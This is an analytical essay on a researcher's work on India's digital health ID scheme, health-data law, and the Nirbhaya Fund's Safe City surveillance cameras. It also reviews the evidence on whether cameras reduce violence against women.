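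She accepts that this could improve care, because a new doctor could see which drugs a patient is allergic to and patients would no longer lose their papers. She spent eight days in Chandigarh, one of the pilot areas, and held 19 interviews in all, 16 of them in person. She never received official permission to interview staff in public facilities, so she found many of her contacts through health workers' unions.

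The Health ID was voluntary under national policy, but Chandigarh's health department told its workers over WhatsApp that it was mandatory for every citizen. A medical intern said he had daily targets, and that staff withheld a patient's medicine until the intern had signed to confirm that the patient had an ID. Staff also told patients they would need one to get vaccinated, which he did not believe himself. His account is the best evidence in either report, because he was describing his own conduct and had nothing to gain from it. It comes from a single city in the scheme's first year, though Radhakrishnan also cites press reports of people elsewhere getting IDs without their consent when they were vaccinated.

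The scheme also had more ordinary problems. One relative could register a whole family with one phone. Some patients ended up with two IDs, which split the history the scheme was supposed to unite. Registration took five minutes with Aadhaar and 15 with a phone number, so staff preferred Aadhaar. When a patient couldn't think of a password, staff made one from the patient's name using a fixed formula.

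### Insurers and patient rights

Radhakrishnan says policy treats health data as a commodity by letting people other than doctors and patients draw value from it. The mission's data policy allowed hospitals to share anonymised data for research and for developing diagnostic products, and under an earlier government plan, the national analytics platform would focus first on health insurance. Even the promise that patients would "own" their data describes it as property. She argues that ownership would not protect patients anyway, because nobody owns the statistics about their neighbourhood that an insurer might use to set a premium.

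Radhakrishnan's main example is an imaginary patient, Kranti, who has a family history of diabetes and wears a fitness tracker. The tracker's maker, GOQii, shares data with her insurer, Max Bupa, which gives discounts to customers with good health scores. The partnership was real, but it dates from 2018, before the mission existed. Radhakrishnan supposes that the insurer could use the linked records of Kranti's relatives to predict diabetes and charge Kranti more or refuse to cover her, though she presents no case of this happening. Insurers could reply that they have always priced risk and that a discount for exercise is harmless. She argues that people who can't afford the device or meet the target pay more than those who can, and that better prediction leaves the sickest with the highest premiums or no cover. This is a reasonable worry about private insurance in general, and the Health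 ID could make the problem worse.

The report covers six patient rights. The remedies below come from the report and from *Safeguarding patient rights within a digital ecosystem through a feminist framework*, a brief with 15 recommendations.

| Right | Threat | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Relatives enrol adults who do not know about it. | Ask every able adult directly, in local languages and not only in writing. |
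| Choice | Clinics refuse medicine without an ID. | Guarantee care without one and penalise refusals. |
| Privacy | Passwords are easy to guess, and linked records can expose a stigmatised illness. | Set security rules and accept identity documents other than Aadhaar. |
| Control | Policy offers ownership, which cannot stop predictions from other people's data. | Base the law on bodily integrity and tell patients which data decided their case. |
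| Clinical care | Software with fixed menus may narrow a doctor's judgement. | Study electronic records in pilot areas before using them nationwide. |
| Accountability | Nobody knows who is liable when a wrong record leads to wrong treatment. | Settle liability in law and give companies a duty of care. |

Radhakrishnan saw the problems with choice, consent and passwords herself, but those with clinical care and liability were mostly predictions by experts she interviewed. On privacy, she cites a precedent that she also uses in an essay for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, *Your Health Data is Others’ Wealth* (2021). In 2015, India's AIDS control organisation urged states to collect the Aadhaar numbers of people with HIV, and many patients dropped out of treatment for fear of exposure, so the threat to their data also became a threat to their bodies.

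### Sharing data for research

The case for sharing health data is that medical research depends on large numbers of patients. *From Information to Valuable Asset* (2020), an article on the trade in health data, notes that training medical algorithms requires huge datasets. The hospital director in Radhakrishnan's earlier study of eye screening suggested that a tool trained on foreign patients may miss what is common in India. If only confident, educated patients agree to share their data, the tools will probably work best for them and worst for the sick-poor.

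Radhakrishnan proposes limiting anonymised data to a fixed set of users and purposes, because researchers have shown that people in it can often be re-identified. She wants the limits to take account of a 2018 draft health data law that banned all commercial use and barred insurers, employers and drug companies from access. Under such a law, a university could presumably keep using the data to study tuberculosis, but a company probably could not use it to develop an eye-screening algorithm, even if the product later saved poor patients' sight. Her proposals therefore deal well with insurers but only partly with medical research. Banning harmful uses, such as setting premiums, no matter who holds the data, would protect Kranti while restricting research less.

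### Indian law in late 2026

In 2021, Radhakrishnan complained that India had no proper data protection law. India passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023, and the government issued detailed rules under it in November 2025. According to Nagar's *Govt notifies final DPDP Rules* (2025), the rules require clear notices, reports of data breaches, limits on how long organisations keep data, and safeguards for children. An order in 2026 clarified how consent works for children and people with disabilities (India Briefing, *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India*, 2026).

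Most of these duties do not apply yet. The rules on notice and data security take effect 18 months after publication, according to Bar and Bench's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025*. The Delhi government's IT department gives the date as 14 May 2027, but Rijo (2026), in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*, says the duties and penalties start on 13 May.

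One part did take effect in November 2026. Companies worth at least 2 crore rupees (20 million) can now apply to become consent managers, which will help people control their consent to the use of their data (IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026)). The Data Protection Board is supposed to assess the applications, but as of 14 November, six months after the ministry advertised the posts, it had no chairperson or members (Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026)).

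The health scheme has moved faster than the law. The government took it nationwide in September 2021 and renamed it the Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission. Clear notices should help patients who would otherwise sign five pages they have not read, but they will do little for someone whose clinic is withholding her medicine, because she has no real choice even if she understands the notice. She would need an authority that can punish the clinic, and in mid-November 2026 the Board had nobody to hear her complaint.

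## Police cameras and doctoral research at MIT, 2022–2026

Radhakrishnan left India partly because research critical of the government had become too hard to continue there. In 2022 she told Walter that non-profits were losing their funding, organisations in her field were having to close, and people who dissented risked prosecution. At MIT she became an Ida M. Green Fellow in HASTS. According to Response-ability.tech, Walter's organisation, HASTS students use methods from history and anthropology to study how science and technology shape the world and are shaped by it.

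She received a master's degree in science, technology and society from MIT in February 2025. The latest dated record of her doctoral work is a fieldwork grant from that April. News from MIT HASTS in 2026 covers other doctoral students, some in their sixth or eighth year, but does not mention her. She is probably still working on the dissertation, since it was due to include a full year of fieldwork after the grant.

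### The Safe City study

The Indian government announced the Nirbhaya Fund for women's safety in 2013, after a gang rape and murder in Delhi the previous December. The fund's largest project is Safe City, a programme in eight cities that includes cameras with facial recognition. Deccan Herald reported that Delhi's share was to be 663.67 crore (about 6.64 billion) rupees, for a system that would also track individuals, read number plates and show live video in patrol vans.

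In 2022 Radhakrishnan and Catherine D'Ignazio of MIT's Data + Feminism Lab planned a study of how women's groups would spend the money. They wanted to interview people, publish the results on an online map and website, and help community groups use them to influence policy, according to *Feminist Smart Cities*, the MIT Leventhal Center for Advanced Urbanism's page on the seed grant they won in 2023.

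Radhakrishnan did the fieldwork in Kolkata, Delhi, Mumbai and Bengaluru in July and August 2023. She held interviews and group discussions in English, Hindi and Bangla with 24 people from 10 organisations that work on gender-based violence, including groups led by sex workers and groups for trans and queer people. She then led the analysis, with help from D'Ignazio, Bianchi Dy and Natasha Ansari. In January 2024 the team set up an advisory committee of two Mumbai organisations, Point of View and Red Dot Foundation, and three in Kolkata that chose to stay anonymous. The committee led decisions on the format, audience and design principles, and Dy designed a website and a zine, or illustrated booklet (MIT Data + Feminism Lab's *Methodology*).

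The study was participatory mainly in its last stage, because Radhakrishnan and D'Ignazio had chosen the question, and Radhakrishnan had finished the interviews, before the committee existed. The people she interviewed know of many cases because survivors come to them for help, but their views are poor evidence of how many women in these cities want more cameras. They also had an interest in the outcome, because one of the study's proposals is more funding for organisations like theirs.

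### How the Nirbhaya Fund spends its money

*A woman's place is in a safe city*, the website's essay by the MIT Data + Feminism Lab, analyses the fund's budget. Using the government's dashboard for 28 April 2023, the team calculated that 46 per cent of the money was allocated to surveillance and policing, 35 per cent to help for survivors, 12 per cent to legal and judicial measures, and 5 per cent to education and training to prevent violence. The essay gives Safe City's share of the fund as 68 per cent.

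The 46 and 68 per cent cannot be shares of the same total, because Safe City is mostly a surveillance and policing project and can't be larger than the category it belongs to. For the 68 per cent, the team seems to have divided Safe City's approved cost, 2,919.55 crore rupees (about $360 million), by 4,357.62 crore for the whole fund, which actually gives 67 per cent. The 46 per cent comes from a later breakdown of every project by purpose. Panicker (2025) seems to confuse the two in a Hindustan Times column, writing that 46 per cent of the fund went to surveillance and policing "under the Safe City Project".

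A more serious mistake is that the essay treats 4,357.62 crore as the sum announced in the 2013 budget. *Nirbhaya Fund* (2024), a parliamentary reply by the Ministry of Women and Child Development, lists an allocation of 1,000 crore for 2013–14. The yearly allocations add up to exactly 4,357.62 crore by 2019–20 and 7,712.85 crore by 2024–25. Safe City's approved cost is now 2,840.05 crore, or 37 per cent of the 2024–25 total. The table shows the six projects that had received the most money by December 2024.

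| Project | Approved (crore rupees) | Released (crore rupees) | Share of all money released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe City, eight cities | 2,840.05 | 1,577.76 | 27% |
| Fast-track courts for rape and child abuse cases | 1,952.23 | 1,008.14 | 18% |
| One Stop Centres for women facing violence | 867.74 | 925.66 | 16% |
| Emergency number 112 | 385.69 | 364.05 | 6% |
| Railway emergency response | 500.00 | 313.75 | 5% |
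| Vehicle tracking | 463.90 | 220.10 | 4% |

Safe City is still the largest project, but it no longer dominates the fund as the essay suggests. The zine, *A women's place is in a safe city*, reports that almost 73 per cent of the money used went to the home ministry, which is responsible for the police. On the 2024 list, the ministry's share is about 51 per cent, including compensation for victims. The essay's complaint that states left most of the money unspent between 2013 and 2018 is also out of date. Ministries and states had released or used 84 per cent of the Rs 7,990.85 crore allocated up to 2025–26, according to figures in Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir Gets Rs 61.35 Crore Under Nirbhaya Fund*.

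The government's answer to critics is that the fund has no standalone camera project and that cameras are only one part of larger schemes. This is partly fair. Safe City in Lucknow also pays for women's patrols, help desks in police stations and better street lighting, though nearly half of its budget reportedly went on the control room and cameras. The lab's category of "surveillance and policing" puts a help desk and a facial recognition camera together, so the 46 per cent overstates what the fund spends on watching people. Even so, the ministry's list gives some support to the lab's view of its priorities. Officials had appraised a 408.83 crore project to change men's attitudes, but by December 2024 it had no approved budget and had received nothing. (A 484.78 crore plan for village cameras was stuck at the same stage.)

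### Six proposals

The zine sets out six things the state should pay for:

1. **Streets and transport.** Provide walkable footpaths that disabled people can use, good lighting and safe public transport. The government should also stop clearing away street vendors, who keep an eye on the street.
2. **Education.** Teach consent in public schools, run public campaigns, and train police, who often disbelieve or shame survivors.
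3. **Health and shelter.** Strengthen healthcare, counselling and shelters, including homes for trans people that have closed for lack of government money.
4. **Reporting.** Expand helplines, which the social workers unanimously recommended, and One Stop Centres.
5. **Legal help.** Enforce existing protections and make paralegal services easier to find.
6. **Civil society.** Fund grassroots organisations that work on gender-based violence.

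The government already does some of this. The zine lists 769 One Stop Centres, and the number has since risen to 991, with more than 1.5 million women helped. The proposals would be more useful to a finance ministry if they included costs or an order of priority, because they don't show how much money to move from cameras to footpaths. The exception is the proposal to leave vendors alone, which would cost almost nothing.

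The zine does not reject cameras altogether. In Bandra, a suburb of Mumbai, residents had filed more than 20 reports of chain snatching between 7 and 8 pm on a few lanes, but the local police inspector had no record of any. After seeing the reports, the police moved their patrol to that hour. Residents gave their security guards whistles, and a local politician had cameras installed. According to the zine, the area became safer. Because these measures were taken together, nobody can say how much the cameras contributed, and the crime was theft rather than sexual violence. The case does show that women's reports can help the police without new technology on the street.

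### When cameras help and harm

In her master's thesis, *Geographies of Selective Surveillance* (2025), supervised by Dwaipayan Banerjee, Radhakrishnan studied how street-level trans sex workers in Kolkata and Muslims in Mumbai experience public and private cameras. As in her earlier work, she started from what oppressed people know about the system. Her term "geographies of selective surveillance" refers to areas where residents encounter the state mainly through police pickets and everyday violence, and much less through public services or the courts. Police there have wide discretion over whom to watch and how to respond.

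She analyses these places with the matrix of domination, the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins's framework for how systems of power such as gender, class and religion combine. A trans sex worker, for example, may attract police attention because of her gender, work and poverty, so a reform that dealt with only one might not help her much. Radhakrishnan calls surveillance empowering when it lets people control or benefit from a situation in a way that weakens this matrix.

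She finds that cameras can do that by providing evidence. Police often refuse to believe people from these groups, and a recording can show that someone attacked them or that an accusation against them is false. Her team's essay gives the example of Nalasopara, which it describes as a Muslim-majority slum in Mumbai, where residents put up their own cameras in 2013 to expose false arrests during communal violence.

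Cameras can also make existing abuses easier, whether by officials seeking private gain or by neighbours policing other people's morals. The zine reports complaints from street-level sex workers that police use footage to harass them and extract bribes from their clients. Police cameras can also be unwelcome when no corruption is involved. In 2012 police in Odisha put two cameras on a beach in Puri to deter men who bothered women, but removed the cameras after women protested at being watched while they swam.

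Radhakrishnan defines empowerment narrowly. A camera that helps a woman recover a stolen necklace benefits her but does not weaken the matrix, so the case would not count as empowerment. The definition works better for judging whether cameras change the position of a whole group than whether they are useful to one person.

She concludes that how surveillance feels depends on how people use power on the ground, not on laws and policies. This is a good warning against relying on rules alone, because a right to see police footage is little use if the officer at the desk refuses to take a complaint. But it understates the importance of law. In her own dissertation proposal, she writes that sex workers are especially vulnerable to cameras because soliciting in public is a crime in India. If soliciting were legal, an officer with a recording of a sex worker and her client would have much less to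 threaten them with.

The thesis is more favourable to cameras than her earlier statements were. In 2022, before the fieldwork, she told Walter that "surveillance actually produces its own kind of violence", and she described the Safe City study partly as a search for ways to counter it. The lab's later essay says that surveillance is not always harmful. The two positions are consistent, because in 2022 she was criticising the claim that state cameras prevent violence, and she later found that some people can use recordings after violence has happened. The new view is more useful because it leads to practical questions about who owns a camera and who can get the footage.

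### Sex workers and digital policing

In her dissertation project, Radhakrishnan studies these questions among street-based sex workers in Mumbai. The Wenner-Gren Foundation, which funds anthropological research, approved a grant for it on 9 April 2025. In the project summary, *Soliciting under Surveillance*, she proposed a year of fieldwork with sex workers and police to find out how cameras, facial recognition and AI change policing, informal networks of power, and people's ability to act for themselves. She expected to find sex workers using surveillance systems to get justice that had been out of reach. She does not appear to have published any results yet.

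Including the police is an improvement on the Safe City study, whose interviews were all with civil society organisations. Officers could explain what they do with the footage, although those who take bribes have good reason to refuse interviews or lie in them.

Older forms of policing, which don't need cameras, still matter in Mumbai. In June 2025 police with vans began raiding Kamathipura, the city's historic red-light district, and shut all its brothels, leaving many women in debt. Sex workers told BehanBox that the aim was to clear valuable land (*Raids Meant To Scare Us Into Leaving, Clear Kamathipura For Redevelopment*, 2025).

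Other researchers had already studied surveillance cameras in India from the point of view of the people being filmed. Rathi and Tandon (2019), in *Capturing Gender and Class Inequities*, examined Delhi's camera programme and found that people's experience of it depended on class as well as gender, with the cameras trained on already marginalised people. Kamath and Neethi (2021), in *Body Politics and the Politics of Technology*, studied women who sold sex on the streets of Bengaluru. Redevelopment had pushed them out of public places, so they relied more on mobile phones, while cameras monitored the streets and television crews exposed them as immoral.

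*CCTVs in garment factories*, a study by Radhakrishnan's former employer, the Internet Democracy Project, had already raised the idea that cameras are better for evidence than for deterrence. It covered workplaces in Bengaluru where more than 80 per cent of the workers are women. Radhakrishnan mainly adds the argument that the value of the evidence depends on who controls it, and a year with sex workers and police would be a good test of that.

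### Do cameras reduce violence against women?

Nobody seems to have compared similar Indian streets with and without Safe City cameras to see whether violence against women fell. The best general evidence is *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (2019), a review by Piza and colleagues of 40 years of research. They support the continued use of cameras, but mainly against vehicle and property crime, and not on their own. Cameras worked better when someone actively watched the screens and when police or councils combined them with other measures.

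Lucknow shows how hard those conditions are to meet. In The Wire's *Watched but Unprotected* (2025), a technical expert on the project said it had about 1,061 cameras, 700 of them with working AI meant to detect actions such as fighting or stalking. When the software flags one, an operator in the control room checks the images and passes real cases to the nearest patrol. The room received 5,000 to 6,000 alerts a day, and staff estimated that only about 10 per cent were valid. It had 10 to 15 operators per shift and, until September 2025, closed at 8 pm.

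In March 2025 an autorickshaw driver picked up a woman in Lucknow at about 1.30 am and took her far off her route. He and his brother allegedly raped and murdered her. The vehicle had no number plate and passed 163 cameras, but an investigating officer told The Wire that none of them produced a live alert. Police used the footage afterwards to trace the route. Of the more than 15 women and trans people The Wire interviewed across the city, one said the cameras made her feel safer. That is a small sample and a single case, but the staffing figures, which came from people who run the system, suggest that it could not have protected anyone at night.

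Other reports are more favourable. Priyadarshini (2025) describes a study in which the Indian Institute of Management in Bangalore credits 59,802 cameras, along with emergency call boxes and control centres, with making 93 cities safer for women. Because the study assesses these measures together, the cameras' own effect is impossible to isolate. Malpani and Chablani, in *Impact of CCTV surveillance on Crime*, found a significant fall in crime after cameras were installed in one Indian district, but they looked at property offences, and Malpani is a police superintendent. Their result fits the international evidence, but little can be concluded from it about harassment.

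The evidence for the lab's alternatives is also mixed. Better street lighting has cut violent and property crime by an average of 21 per cent, according to the British College of Policing's *Physical environment interventions*, which warns that such research often does not single out violence against women. Public transport has more direct support. Garg (2025), in *Safe Travels*, compared police areas in Delhi as metro stations opened at different times between 2016 and 2019, and found that reports of sexual harassment in public places fell by 29 per cent after an area got its first station. Many women never report harassment, so the true change could be larger or smaller, but no study of Indian cameras offers a comparable result. Researchers have worked with the Hyderabad police on a trial of patrols at 350 hotspots (J-PAL's *Street Police Patrolling Effects To Reduce Crime Against Women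 in Public Spaces*), so a proper experiment with cameras should be possible too.

After a series of sexual assault and stalking cases in September 2026, Delhi's chief minister, Rekha Gupta, announced 50,000 more cameras and 100,000 smart streetlights for women's safety (Hindustan Times' *Delhi to install 1 lakh smart streetlights, 50,000 CCTV cameras* (2026)). If the city installed the lights first in some areas and the cameras first in others, researchers could compare the two much as Garg compared metro stations. They would need to survey women as well as count police reports, since women who trust the police more may report more incidents. In December the Supreme Court urged Delhi's police to strengthen patrols, and the authorities promised to report further progress by February (Hindustan Times' *Make Delhi safest place on earth, Supreme Court tells police* (2026)).

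Oversight has not kept up with the spread of police cameras. In *Policed by Code*, Mishra (2026) scored Indian cities on how well they govern AI policing, and none got more than 2.5 out of 5 on key regulatory measures. In Hyderabad, one of the Safe City cities, a facial recognition system is linked to more than 600,000 cameras.

### A research centre in India

Radhakrishnan hopes to found a research centre where local women would work out their own responses to new digital technologies, with help from researchers. She told Walter that she knew of no Indian centre that did this. The Safe City study partly tested the method, but participation began late. A permanent centre could correct this because the same groups could help choose each new question.

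Funding would be harder to find. Her research at MIT has depended on grants from the university and an American foundation. According to the zine, the Indian government is using the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act, which governs donations from abroad, to cut off funding for civil society groups. A centre that criticised police cameras would probably have to raise most of its money in India.
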